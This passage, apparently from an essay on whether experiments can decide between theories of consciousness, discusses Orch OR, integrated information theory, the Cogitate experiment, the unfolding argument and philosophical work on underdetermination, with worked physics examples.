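Unlike Kastrup, the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose a change to physics, and their theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), includes an equation for it. Penrose thinks human mathematical understanding goes beyond what any computer program can do, so the brain must use a physical process that can't be computed. Most logicians reject this argument. Penrose looks for the uncomputable process in the collapse of quantum states, which he attributes to gravity.

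When an object is in a superposition of two places, its mass is arranged in two ways at once. Penrose proposes that this is unstable and lasts for a time of about

τ = ħ / E

where E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements. An electron's E is so small that its superposition would last longer than the age of the universe. A cat's would vanish almost at once.

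Hameroff suggested that this might matter in the brain's microtubules, which are hollow tubes inside neurons built from a protein called tubulin. In Orch OR, many tubulins enter a joint superposition, other processes in the cell "orchestrate" it, and it collapses when it reaches Penrose's limit. Each collapse is a moment of experience, and its outcome influences how the neuron fires. Collapse therefore gives rise to consciousness, rather than consciousness causing collapse as in the theory discussed by Chalmers and McQueen.

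If these moments come 40 times a second, τ is 0.025 seconds and E has to be about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. Penrose and Hameroff estimated that this takes about 20 billion tubulins. The superposition also has to last the full 0.025 seconds. Tegmark also calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would decohere in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and got 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. Even the longer time is 250 times too short, so they proposed that cells have further ways of shielding microtubules from disturbance.

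### Tests of Orch OR

Hameroff thinks anaesthetic gases cause unconsciousness by acting on microtubules. In 2024 the neuroscientist Michael Wiest and his students at Wellesley College tested part of this idea by giving rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then the anaesthetic isoflurane. The treated rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex that makes them turn upright, a large effect compared with the usual variation between tests. The researchers concluded that isoflurane works partly through microtubules, which they regard as support for quantum theories of consciousness.

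The first conclusion is reasonable, though the experiment was small and other laboratories should repeat it. The second goes much further than the data. Microtubules also help transport supplies along a neuron and maintain its connections, so stabilising them could affect anaesthesia through ordinary cell biology. Nobody measured a superposition in the rats. If the delay had a probability of 0.6 given Orch OR and 0.3 given ordinary biology, the likelihood ratio would be only 2.

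A stricter test came from particle physics. The physicist Lajos Diósi had independently developed a detailed model in which gravity causes collapse, and collapse constantly jostles particles at random. Charged particles emit radiation when jostled, so matter should give off very faint X-rays and gamma rays. Researchers looked for this radiation with a germanium detector deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy and didn't find it.

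The less each particle's mass is spread out, the stronger the collapse and the brighter the expected glow. The result means that the mass must be spread over at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about ten times the value that the simplest version of the model gives for germanium. In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi and three colleagues applied this limit to Orch OR and concluded that the theory is highly implausible if it relies on that version of the model.

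A rough calculation shows why. Penrose and Hameroff's figure of 20 billion tubulins assumes that each atomic nucleus is in two positions about one nucleus-width apart. If the mass of the nucleus is spread over the larger distance, the two arrangements almost completely overlap and E falls by a factor of about 10¹³. The brain would then need about 10²⁴ tubulins, but it has only about 10²⁰. Separating the two positions by the width of an atom would reduce the number needed to about 10¹⁵, roughly the tubulin in a million neurons, but such a large superposition would be even harder to protect from decoherence.

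Defenders of Orch OR reply that the detector tested Diósi's model, not Penrose's. Penrose never specified random jostling, so his version need not produce any radiation. That reply is fair, but it leaves his version with less detail to test. Physicists could still test the formula for τ directly by putting a tiny crystal or mirror into a superposition and checking whether it collapses in the predicted time. That would test Penrose's physics, but it would not reveal whether a collapse feels like anything.

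Orch OR is hard to classify as a mind-first view. In the interview, Koch first lists collapse in microtubules among the physicalist theories and later says that Penrose wants consciousness "right at the bottom". Both descriptions have some basis. In later versions of the theory, every gravitational collapse in the universe involves a flicker of "proto-conscious" experience, and brains organise these flickers into a mind. Someone who takes the flickers as basic is close to panpsychism, except that the simplest experiences belong to events rather than particles. A physicalist could use the same equation and say that a flicker is just the collapse. Both would expect the same delay in the rats and the same lack of a signal under Gran Sasso.

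## Can an experiment show which physical systems are conscious?

A panpsychist and a physicalist can agree about everything a device does and still disagree about whether it feels anything. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) describes three circuits that each count coins at a tollbooth and open the gate at the eighth. Each circuit has three on-off units and steps through the same cycle of eight internal states. The circuits differ only in how their units influence each other. According to IIT, one circuit has a very simple experience, another has an even simpler one, and the third has no experience as a whole because it splits into two separate parts. A functionalist would give the same answer for all three, and testing how the circuits respond to coins could not settle the disagreement.

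### Why there is no thermometer for consciousness

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, point out that consciousness researchers have no instrument that measures experience the way a thermometer measures temperature. Physicists can test whether temperature depends on the average energy of molecules by measuring each with a separate instrument and checking whether the results agree. Consciousness researchers predict a person's experience from a brain scan and then compare the prediction with what the person says or does. But a single physical state of the person's brain determines both the scan result and the person's words.

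The contrast isn't perfect, because molecules also move the thermometer. But nobody doubts that thermometers respond to temperature, whereas people dispute whether the outputs of a coin counter or a computer respond to any experience.

Researchers can sometimes tell what a person is experiencing without asking. When each eye is shown a different moving pattern, for example, reflexive eye movements reveal which pattern the person consciously sees. But researchers know this only because they first compared the eye movements with what people reported seeing. They can't make that comparison for a proton, because protons don't report anything.

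### How IIT decides what is conscious

IIT gives definite answers even for systems that can't report. The dyad, two units A and B that swap states at every step, shows how. If A is 1 and B is 0, the next state is certain to be A = 0 and B = 1. To find out how integrated the dyad is, a theorist imagines cutting the connection from A to B, which means replacing the signal with a coin toss. The expected next state then has a probability of only ½. The loss is

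loss = p × log₂(p / p_cut) = 1 × log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit

Here p is the probability of the next state before the cut and p_cut is its probability afterwards. Cutting the connection from B to A also loses 1 bit. The theorist does a similar calculation for the previous state.

Now suppose A gets its signal from outside and B no longer affects it. IIT counts a system as integrated only if every possible "cut" in the influence between its parts loses something. Cutting B's influence on A loses nothing, because B has none, so this pair scores zero. Any larger network in which signals travel only forwards also scores zero.

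The latest version of IIT uses two numbers. Small φ measures how much a set of units would lose from its least damaging cut. Under the theory, a set is conscious if its φ is higher than that of every set that overlaps with it. Capital Φ measures how much consciousness the set has. It adds up the integration of all the parts that have their own causes and effects within the set, and of the ways those causes and effects overlap.

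A system's Φ depends far more on how its units are connected than on how many it has. Six units in a ring, each copying the one behind it, have a Φ of 7.65. Albantakis and colleagues calculated a Φ of 6,747 for another six units, connected in a lattice with many cross-links. Two of the coin counters have Φ values of 21.01 and 3.64, and the one that splits has a φ of zero.

All these figures come from idealised networks. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) stress in *Integrated information theory* that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system, and that Φ isn't well defined for brains. The formula requires the probability of the next state given only the present state, but in most workable descriptions of a brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones.

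Researchers therefore use substitutes, the most successful of which is the perturbational complexity index. A researcher sends a magnetic pulse through the scalp and measures how varied the brain's electrical response is. In waking people the response is varied and spreads widely, while in deep sleep and under anaesthesia it is uniform and stays local. Doctors use the index to assess brain-injured patients. IIT inspired the index, but Barrett and colleagues think the results fit weaker versions of IIT equally well, and arguably rival theories too. In the weaker versions, integration accompanies consciousness in brains but isn't identical to it everywhere.

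### Dust, grids and silent neurons

IIT comes close to implying panpsychism, though it doesn't assume it. Barrett and colleagues describe a universe divided into non-overlapping patches, each with its own experience. Nearly all of these patches are so simple that IIT's supporters call them "ontological dust". A stone probably has no experience of its own, though all its matter belongs to patches that do. Constitutive panpsychists think a human mind is made of smaller minds, but under IIT, neurons stop having separate experiences when they form a larger conscious whole.

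The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large enough grid of logic gates would have more Φ than a person, even if every gate were inactive. Barrett and colleagues reply that the grid would experience only unchanging empty space. This makes the result less strange, but IIT officially treats Φ as the amount of consciousness, so its supporters have to accept that the grid would be more conscious than a person or change what Φ means. An experiment can't settle the matter, because an inactive grid does nothing. Kleiner and Hoel caution that a strange prediction doesn't refute a theory unless there is something to compare the prediction with.

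IIT's claim about silent neurons sounds easier to test. Albantakis and colleagues calculated Φ for a network of five units. Φ is 10.79 when one of the units is on, and somewhat higher when that unit is off but could still switch on. Disabling the unit so that it can never switch on lowers Φ to 3.31, even though the unit was already off. If IIT is right, silent neurons in a brain contribute to experience as long as they could have fired, so disabling them should change the experience. Someone who thinks neurons matter only through the signals they send would expect no change.

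Suppose an experimenter disables a patch of a volunteer's neurons that would have stayed silent for the next five seconds anyway. Her other neurons get the same signals as before, so she says the same things. If IIT is right, her experience has changed, but she can't report the change. If the patch would have fired when she tried to describe what she saw, disabling it could change her report, but then a functionalist would expect a change too.

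### IIT and digital computers

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, ask whether a computer that could do everything a human does would also experience what a human does. They argue that only a theory that starts from experience and states necessary and sufficient conditions for it can give a principled answer. IIT's answer depends on the hardware. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an ordinary computer probably breaks up into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever program it runs. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) objects that this applies even to a computer perfectly simulating a human brain. Yet under IIT, a silicon brain whose parts influenced each other as neurons do would be conscious.

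*AI and Consciousness* reads IIT more generously, as implying that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious. This is compatible with the other accounts only if the consciousness belongs to small pieces of the hardware. On either reading, IIT implies that if the same chatbot ran on an ordinary chip and on a brain-like one, only the brain-like machine would have much experience. Both machines would describe their feelings in the same words, so nothing they wrote could show whether this was true.

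### The Cogitate experiment

Supporters of IIT do expect different results from their rivals in experiments on ordinary human brains. IIT's main competitor is global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex at the front. Supporters of IIT usually place consciousness towards the back of the brain, where the wiring looks more like a lattice.

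In the Cogitate Consortium, supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed in advance on the predictions and what would count as a pass. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 256 people: 120 had fMRI scans, 102 had MEG scans, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, which faced left, right or forwards and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. All the images were easy to see, so faintness could not explain a missing brain signal.

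| Question | IIT prediction | Result | GNWT prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers decode what a person sees? | At the back; adding prefrontal data won't help | Held | In prefrontal cortex too | Held for face or object, mostly failed for orientation |
| What happens while the picture stays on? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Held for face or object, failed for orientation | Prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and when it vanishes | Burst at the start, none at the end |
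| Which areas synchronise? | Early visual areas and face or object areas, for as long as the picture lasts | Failed: synchrony was brief | Prefrontal cortex and face or object areas, briefly | Failed on the planned measure, held on an exploratory one |

The missing burst is the worst result for GNWT. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern in the planned analysis, although many responded strongly when the picture appeared. The brief synchrony is the worst result for IIT, though only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, so the study could have missed a lasting signal there. Even IIT's successful prediction about duration had only modest support, since just 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was shown.

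These results are evidence about where the brain handles conscious vision, but nobody measured Φ. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of either theory could change their minds about the brain areas involved without giving up its core. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* adds that several theories make the same predictions about brain areas, so a failed prediction counts against more than one theory. None of this favours panpsychism or physicalism. A Russellian panpsychist could accept GNWT as an account of which brain processes people can report and still think that electrons have experiences.

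Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) published a protocol in February for testing the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Ferrante and colleagues expect animal studies to supply recordings from single neurons, which their own data lacked. But monkeys and mice can report what they see only through trained behaviour, so inferring experience from their reports takes more steps than it does with humans.

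### The charge of pseudoscience

Supporters of rival theories have at times argued bitterly, according to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*. In September 2023, after the first Cogitate results became public, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. A group of critics made the case at greater length in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. They objected to IIT's panpsychist consequences, among other things, and worried that it would lead people to give moral rights to things that feel nothing. Tononi and his colleagues defended the theory in the same journal.

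Barrett and colleagues, who don't fully accept IIT, reply that panpsychism is compatible with empirical science and that every view of consciousness looks implausible on close inspection. They suggest calling what the dust has "proto-consciousness", which might ease the worry about rights.

"Pseudoscience" seems the wrong word for a theory whose supporters agreed on a test in advance and then helped publish the result when a prediction failed. The critics have a stronger case against the claim that consciousness is the same thing as a certain causal structure everywhere in the universe. The Cogitate experiment didn't test that claim, and no one can calculate the value of Φ for a brain, which a test would need. A very general argument suggests that the claim may be untestable in principle.

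### The unfolding argument

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that networks with very different wiring can behave identically. A small example is a device with two units, A and B, that responds to a lamp. Both units start at 0. At each step, B copies A's last value. A copies B's last value if the lamp is off and takes the opposite of that value if the lamp is on. After three steps, the device answers "yes" if A is 1 and "no" if A is 0. If the lamp goes on, off, off, A takes the values 1, 0, 1 and the answer is "yes". If the lamp goes on, off, on, A ends at 0 and the answer is "no". This network is recurrent because A and B keep influencing each other. Cutting the connection in either direction loses information, so IIT implies that the device has a small amount of experience.

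To unfold the network, an engineer builds three pairs of units, one for each step. The first pair responds to the lamp's first state and passes its values to the second pair, which responds to the lamp's second state, and so on. No pair sends values back to an earlier one. If the lamp goes on, off, off, the three copies of A take the values 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is again "yes". The two devices give the same answer for all eight possible lamp sequences. But the new device is feedforward, so as a whole it has a φ of zero and no experience.

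The same trick works for larger networks, though an unfolded brain would be absurdly big. Doerig and colleagues then argue as follows:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that rely on people's reports.
2. For every recurrent network there is a feedforward one with the same inputs and outputs.
3. No experiment can distinguish the two except by looking inside them.
4. Scientists can't treat what they find inside as a sign of consciousness, because how it relates to consciousness is what they want to know.

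Suppose surgeons replaced the part of a woman's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that sent the same signals to the rest of her brain. She would still say that she enjoyed the sound of the rain. If a supporter of IIT believes her, then a feedforward system can support conscious hearing and IIT is false. If the supporter doesn't believe her, no experiment could show that the supporter is wrong. Doerig and colleagues also show that an engineer could do the reverse by adding a recurrent network to a device and canceling out its effect on the output. The device would then report seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it was smelling ham.

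Defenders of IIT mostly attack the fourth premise. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises a reply in which they argue that scientists may use what they know about the inside of humans to judge whether something else is conscious. The defenders also accuse Doerig and colleagues of assuming functionalism from the start.

This reply is reasonable up to a point. Doctors already apply the perturbational complexity index to patients who can't speak, because it matched the reports of people who could. That extrapolation is fairly small, since the patients have human brains. Extrapolating to an unfolded brain is a much larger step, and the only obvious way to check it would be to ask the unfolded brain, whose answer supporters of IIT don't count as evidence. Experiments on people can strengthen or weaken the case for IIT, but its claim about the unfolded brain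 has to rest on extrapolation, as does the functionalist claim that the unfolded brain is conscious.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that IIT implies consciousness has no effects. They argue that if the same reports occur with or without consciousness, nobody should trust reports about experience, including the ones that inspired IIT. This resembles Carroll's argument against Goff and has the same weakness. If an experience is a causal structure, it can cause a report in a human brain even though something else would cause the same report in an unfolded brain.

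### Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma

Doerig and colleagues thought functionalist theories escaped their argument, but Kleiner and Hoel think nearly every theory of consciousness faces a problem. They compare the internal data a theorist uses to predict an experience with the reports an experimenter uses to infer it.

If the internal data can vary while the reports stay the same, someone could swap the system for another that gives identical reports but for which the theorist would predict a different experience. The experimenter infers the same experience both times, so at least one prediction conflicts with that inference. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either the theory is already false or every inference from report to experience is wrong. If the reports completely fix the internal data that the theorist uses, the predictions can never conflict with the inferences, and the theory is unfalsifiable.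 For example, someone who defines being conscious of a face as being able to report a face will never find a person who reports a face without being conscious of it.

Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies that the damaging swaps don't exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) applies a different swap to functionalism, replacing the original with the shortest program that computes the same function. If a functionalist theory's verdict changes after the swap, there is a mismatch, and if its verdict never changes, the theory is trivial because the verdict depends only on behaviour.

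The dilemma is less damaging in practice than it sounds. Supporters of GNWT predicted a burst of prefrontal activity that didn't appear, so their theory was falsifiable, at least as they applied it to brains. The conclusion that most theories are already false depends on trusting reports from any system that can produce them. But nobody thinks a tape recorder playing the words "I am in pain" refutes theories that imply tape recorders feel nothing.

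Kleiner and Hoel object to the opposite policy of trusting only humans, because nothing an injured octopus did could then count against a theory on which it felt nothing. But trust can come in degrees. Suppose an experimenter thinks a woman is 20 times as likely to report a face if she sees one as if she doesn't. Her report then favours a theory that predicts she sees a face over one that predicts she doesn't by 20 to 1. If the experimenter thinks a machine would give the same report almost as often without any experience, the ratio might be only 1.1, and a report that clearly contradicted a theory's prediction would hardly count against the theory. We can therefore learn a good deal from experiments on people, but little from experiments on unfamiliar machines until we have an independent reason to trust their reports.

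### Joining two brains

Some researchers hope to get around the problem by letting a person find out through their own experience. In *The Feeling of Life Itself* (2019), Koch imagines surgeons linking two people's brains with artificial nerve fibres and gradually adding more. According to IIT, there are two minds as long as each brain has a higher φ than the pair. Once the pair has the higher φ, a single mind with four eyes and two mouths replaces them. A workspace theorist would probably expect a more gradual change, as each brain gained access to more of what the other broadcast.

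Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, may already be a partial case. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their brains. Their family and doctors say that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels. They are still two people with different personalities.

An experimenter could show one partner a picture and ask the other what it is. A correct answer would show that information had crossed the bridge, but two separate minds could also share information. The sudden merger that IIT predicts is even harder to detect. Suppose each brain has a φ of 100 and one extra fibre raises the pair's φ from 99 to 101. IIT predicts that the two minds would then become one, but adding one fibre to millions would barely affect the speech from either mouth, so a listener wouldn't notice the change.

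The partners might know more than the audience, because each might afterwards remember being a single person who saw two rooms at once. But that memory would be a physical trace in one brain, and a workspace theorist who knew which signals had crossed the bridge would expect the same trace, so the memory couldn't settle whether their experiences had merged. Even if it were accurate, it would show that the joined brains had one experience, not that experience is fundamental. A physicalist who accepted IIT would also have predicted the merger. Panpsychists might learn something about the combination problem, but only if they could already rule out two minds sharing information.

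Someone might use a similar bridge to test whether a computer is conscious. If a volunteer reported seeing a new colour after being connected, the computer might have shared an experience with her. It might instead have caused one in her brain without having any of its own, as an electrode can make a person see flashes of light.

### Joining a brain to a quantum computer

Together with Koch and others, Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, has proposed a connection of this kind. Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Testing the conjecture that quantum processes create conscious experience* that an experience occurs whenever a superposition forms, whereas Penrose puts it at the moment of collapse. They think that the structure of the superposition determines what the experience is like, and that entanglement unites the parts of the experience. Superpositions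 form throughout nature, so the conjecture comes close to panpsychism.

It also needs a rule for what counts as a superposition, because without one every photon qualifies. A diagonally polarised photon is in a superposition of horizontal and vertical states, but a horizontally polarised photon is also in a superposition of two diagonal states.

Neven and colleagues outline experiments in quantum biology and discuss future interfaces between brains and quantum computers. If their conjecture is right, entangling qubits in a brain with qubits in a computer should enrich a person's experience. Describing two separate groups of five qubits takes 2⁵ + 2⁵ = 64 amplitudes, but entangling the groups can raise that to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A volunteer could report whether anything felt different. Researchers would first have to find usable qubits in the brain, and Tegmark's decoherence estimates suggest there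 may be none.

Reports would be a problem here too. According to a referee's comments on *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven and colleagues place experience at the formation of a superposition because they fear that entanglement would otherwise allow messages faster than light. The referee called this concern ill-founded. In standard quantum theory, nobody can send a message through entanglement alone. After the connection ends, the experimenter could leave the computer's qubits alone or measure them, which would break the entanglement. The volunteer's brain would have the same probability of producing any given report in both cases, just as the second observer in Hall's experiment could not tell whether the first had looked. If the conjecture is right, her experience might differ between the two cases, but her reports could not reveal the difference.

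If the computer kept sending signals back, the volunteer's reports could depend on the entanglement. An experimenter could compare an entangled connection with an ordinary one and ask her which felt richer. If she consistently reported a difference without knowing which connection was which, that would be good evidence that quantum states in the brain influence what people say about their experience. This would be a major discovery that most neuroscientists would not have expected. But, as with Pearce's interference experiment, a physicalist could expect the same result, in this case by holding that an experience simply is the formation of a certain superposition.

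## What follows when two theories predict the same observations?

When a mind-first theorist makes a successful prediction, a physicalist can often adopt the same equations and interpret them as describing something physical. Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence does not settle which of several theories is true. They have studied it since the early twentieth century, mostly with examples from physics.

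The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* starts with an everyday example. Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. That rules out six oranges, but they might have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Looking in the bag would settle it. Philosophers disagree about whether some scientific theories would remain equally well supported no matter how much evidence anyone gathered.

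### Duhem, Quine and van Fraassen

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction, they also need auxiliary hypotheses, such as assumptions about instruments and surroundings. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory implied, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. In 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they looked for another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory. Panpsychists can likewise respond to the null results on attention and interference by giving up only the claim about attention and keeping panpsychism.

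The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point to all knowledge. He also thought that rival theories could fit every possible observation equally well. Such theories would be "logically incompatible and empirically equivalent", a phrase Bergström quotes in *Underdetermination of Physical Theory*. Quine conjectured this about a complete theory of the world and did not claim that every smaller theory has such a rival.

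Bas van Fraassen gave the standard example in 1980. Newton believed in absolute space, so he thought there was a fact about how fast the whole solar system was moving through it. Suppose we add the same constant velocity v to everything in the universe. A body that would have been at position x at time t is now at

x + vt

If every body in the universe had the same constant velocity v added to its motion, the distances between them would stay the same, because after time t each body's position would have shifted by the same amount, vt. Accelerations would also stay the same, because v never changes. Newton's laws of motion and gravity use only distances, accelerations and masses, so a universe at rest and one drifting at 100 kilometres per second have the same eclipses, tides and collisions. Each value of v gives a different version of the theory. Newton chose zero, but we can't tell by observation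 which version is correct.

Van Fraassen used the example to defend constructive empiricism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008) explains, he thinks that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning right about everything observable. Someone who accepts Newton's theory in this sense doesn't have to choose a value for v.

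Most philosophers prefer to remove the absolute velocity, v, from the theory. Kyle Stanford argues that rivals of this kind just add a claim for which the theory itself implies there can be no evidence. Acuña's *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence* describes how to do without v. In neo-Newtonian space-time, there is no fact about whether a place now is the same place as one a minute ago, so absolute velocity is meaningless. But there is still a fact about which paths are free of forces, and acceleration is a departure from such a path. This preserves what Newton needed to explain why water climbs the sides of a spinning bucket.

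If physicalists treated the claim that charge is experience in the same way, and removed every claim about what charge is in itself, they would also remove their own claim that charge is non-mental. That would leave physics as Russell described it, with no account of the nature of matter. Panpsychists can add that experience differs from v because everyone has a reason to think that some experience exists.

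### Laudan and Leplin's replies

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that philosophers had made too much of empirical equivalence. Their first argument is that the equivalence may not last, because two theories make the same predictions only given certain auxiliary hypotheses and instruments, and these can change.

Absolute velocity is a good example. In the nineteenth century, most physicists thought that light travelled at a fixed speed through a motionless substance called the ether. If they were right, light should have moved at different speeds relative to the Earth in different directions, and physicists could have used the differences to work out how fast the Earth was moving. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this effect in 1887 and didn't find it. The search still made sense, because the new assumption about light implied that different absolute velocities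 would have different observable consequences.

Defenders of underdetermination can respond by comparing whole systems of belief, including all the auxiliary hypotheses. They can also say that underdetermination only requires a theory to have some equivalent rival at any given time, even if that rival changes.

Laudan and Leplin's reply is weak against Russellian panpsychism. A Russellian panpsychist accepts whatever equations physicists discover, so a new instrument or a new theory of matter changes the panpsychist's and the physicalist's predictions in the same way. The reply is more useful where people disagree about which systems are conscious, since an accepted way of detecting experience would let them test their competing claims, though nobody has one for systems that can't report their experiences.

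Laudan and Leplin also reply that theories with the same consequences can have different amounts of support. An observation can support a claim that doesn't imply it. Seeing a black crow, for example, is some evidence that the next crow will be black, even though that claim doesn't imply that the first crow was black. A claim can also imply an observation that doesn't support it. Laudan and Leplin imagine someone who thinks that regular scripture reading brings on puberty in boys. Boys who read scripture do reach puberty, but this doesn't support the claim, because boys who don't read it reach puberty too.

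One of two rival theories may also gain indirect support from a well-supported, more general theory that implies it and not the other. Physicalists could argue this way by citing the long record of physical explanations in chemistry and biology. Panpsychists would answer that those explanations were about structure and behaviour, which they also think are physical.

### Rivals made to order

Some philosophers have tried to show that every theory has a rival that predicts the same observations by giving a general method for constructing one. André Kukla's method turns any theory T into the claim that T's observable consequences are true but T is false. In another version, the rival claim is that the world behaves as T describes whenever someone is observing it and differently the rest of the time.

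Stanford compares such rivals to Descartes's evil demon, who deceives people about everything. They cast doubt on all knowledge equally, so they aren't a special problem for science. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, argues that observations can support one theory more than another even when both predict them. He imagines a geologist who says God created the world in 4004 BC with all its fossils in place. To know which fossils to expect, the geologist has to work out what would have happened over millions of years, then deny that it happened. Norton calls this "gratuitous impoverishment". The fossils are good evidence for an ancient Earth, but nothing about them supports the date 4004 BC.

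Anti-realist idealism is open to the same objection. If an unseen rock on Mars is only the experiences someone would have if they went there, the idealist has to predict those experiences by calculating how wind and frost would have worn down a real rock. Realist idealists avoid the problem because they hold that the rock exists unseen.

Stanford thinks the more serious threat comes from theories nobody has thought of yet. Physicists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then Newton's and then Einstein's. Each time, the evidence that supported the older theory also supported a later one that nobody had yet thought of. If this pattern holds for consciousness, the true account may not be any current form of physicalism, panpsychism or idealism.

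### One theory in two vocabularies

Quine noticed that some apparent rivals differ only in their wording. If someone swapped the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new version would seem to contradict the original but would state the same theory. A less trivial case arose in the 1920s, when physicists found that Heisenberg's matrix mechanics and Schrödinger's wave mechanics could be translated into each other.

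Norton suspects that the rival theories philosophers discuss are often versions of a single theory. Proving that two theories have the same observable consequences requires a manageable description of those consequences, which in practice relies on each theory's own theoretical structure. A short proof is therefore possible only if the two structures closely match. Anything in one theory that has no counterpart in the other isn't needed for the predictions, so it may correspond to nothing real. Norton concludes only that we can't rule out that theories with such a proof are versions of a single theory, not that they must be.

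It is easy to prove that Russellian panpsychism and physicalism predict the same observations, because both use the same equations. But they fail Quine's test for being the same theory, which requires that consistently reinterpreting the terms of one would turn it into the other. In Quine's example, swapping "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook doesn't change the theory, because both words get their meaning from the textbook. "Experience" already has a meaning outside physics, since people use it for toothaches and the taste of coffee. A panpsychist who says that charge is experience means that charge is the same general kind of thing as those. A physicalist who reinterpreted "experience" as "whatever repels like charges" would be making a different claim.

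### Lorentz and Einstein

Hendrik Lorentz explained Michelson and Morley's result without giving up the ether. In his theory, objects moving through the ether shrink along their direction of motion and clocks moving through it run slow. Einstein's special relativity has the same formulas but no ether, and either of two observers moving steadily relative to each other can equally be treated as at rest.

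Suppose Anna floats in space while a ship passes her at 60 percent of the speed of light. Its crew have synchronized two clocks on board with light signals and measured them to be 0.6 light-seconds apart. Anna passes the front clock when it reads 0 and the rear clock when it reads 1 second. Her watch has advanced only 0.8 seconds in between, so the crew conclude that it runs slow.

Einstein agrees with the crew, and also with Anna when she makes similar measurements and concludes that their clocks are slow. If Anna is at rest in the ether, Lorentz would say that only the ship's clocks are really slow. During her 0.8 seconds, each ship clock advances by 0.64 seconds. But the crew set the rear clock 0.36 seconds ahead of the front one, because they wrongly assumed that light travels equally fast in both directions along the ship. So the rear clock reads 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 second as she passes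 it. If the ship were at rest in the ether instead, none of these readings would change.

As Norton notes, Lorentz went on believing in the ether long after 1905, and no measurement could have forced him to stop. Most physicists dropped it because they could choose any steady motion as the ether's state of rest without changing what anyone would observe. They also had indirect evidence. Lorentz had to assume that every force changes with motion in exactly the way that makes motion through the ether undetectable, whereas relativity implies it. When physicists later discovered the nuclear forces, they found that these change with motion in the same way.

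### Bohm's particles and Valentini's proposal

In 1952 David Bohm published a version of quantum theory in which every particle always has a definite position and a wave guides its motion. In standard quantum theory, a particle usually has no definite position until someone measures it. The two theories give the same probabilities in ordinary experiments if the positions of many similarly prepared particles initially follow the Born rule, a condition physicists call quantum equilibrium. Bohm's equations then preserve this condition.

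The match isn't quite exact even then, because Bohm's wave never collapses. Bohm calculated that the unused part of the wave could have observable effects, but compared their probability to that of a kettle freezing on a fire. Norton points out that someone could once have dismissed the difference between treating heat as a basic quantity and as the motion of molecules as equally unlikely to be observed. Physicists eventually observed that difference in very small systems.

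The physicist Antony Valentini goes further and suggests that quantum equilibrium might not always hold. If a wave is spread evenly over the two halves of a box, the Born rule gives a probability of ½ for finding the particle on the left. Out of equilibrium, the particle might be on the left in 60 percent of such boxes. Valentini argues that most matter would have reached equilibrium long ago by mixing, like milk stirred into coffee, but that particles that stopped interacting very early in the universe might still depart from the Born rule.

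Nobody has found such particles, but the proposal is a useful model for mind-first theorists. Valentini got new predictions from an old interpretation by varying something its supporters usually hold fixed. Panpsychism gained new predictions in the same way from the imaginary law that charge weakens when someone falls asleep.

### A photon with almost no mass

In Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, photons have no mass. The physicist Alexandre Proca wrote down equations for a photon that has some. The electrical potential of a charge q at distance r is then

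V = (kq / r) × e^(−r/L)

where L is a length that grows as the photon's mass m shrinks (L = ħ/mc, with c the constant that normally stands for the speed of light). When m is close to zero, L is so long that the extra factor is almost 1 and Maxwell's theory is almost exactly right.

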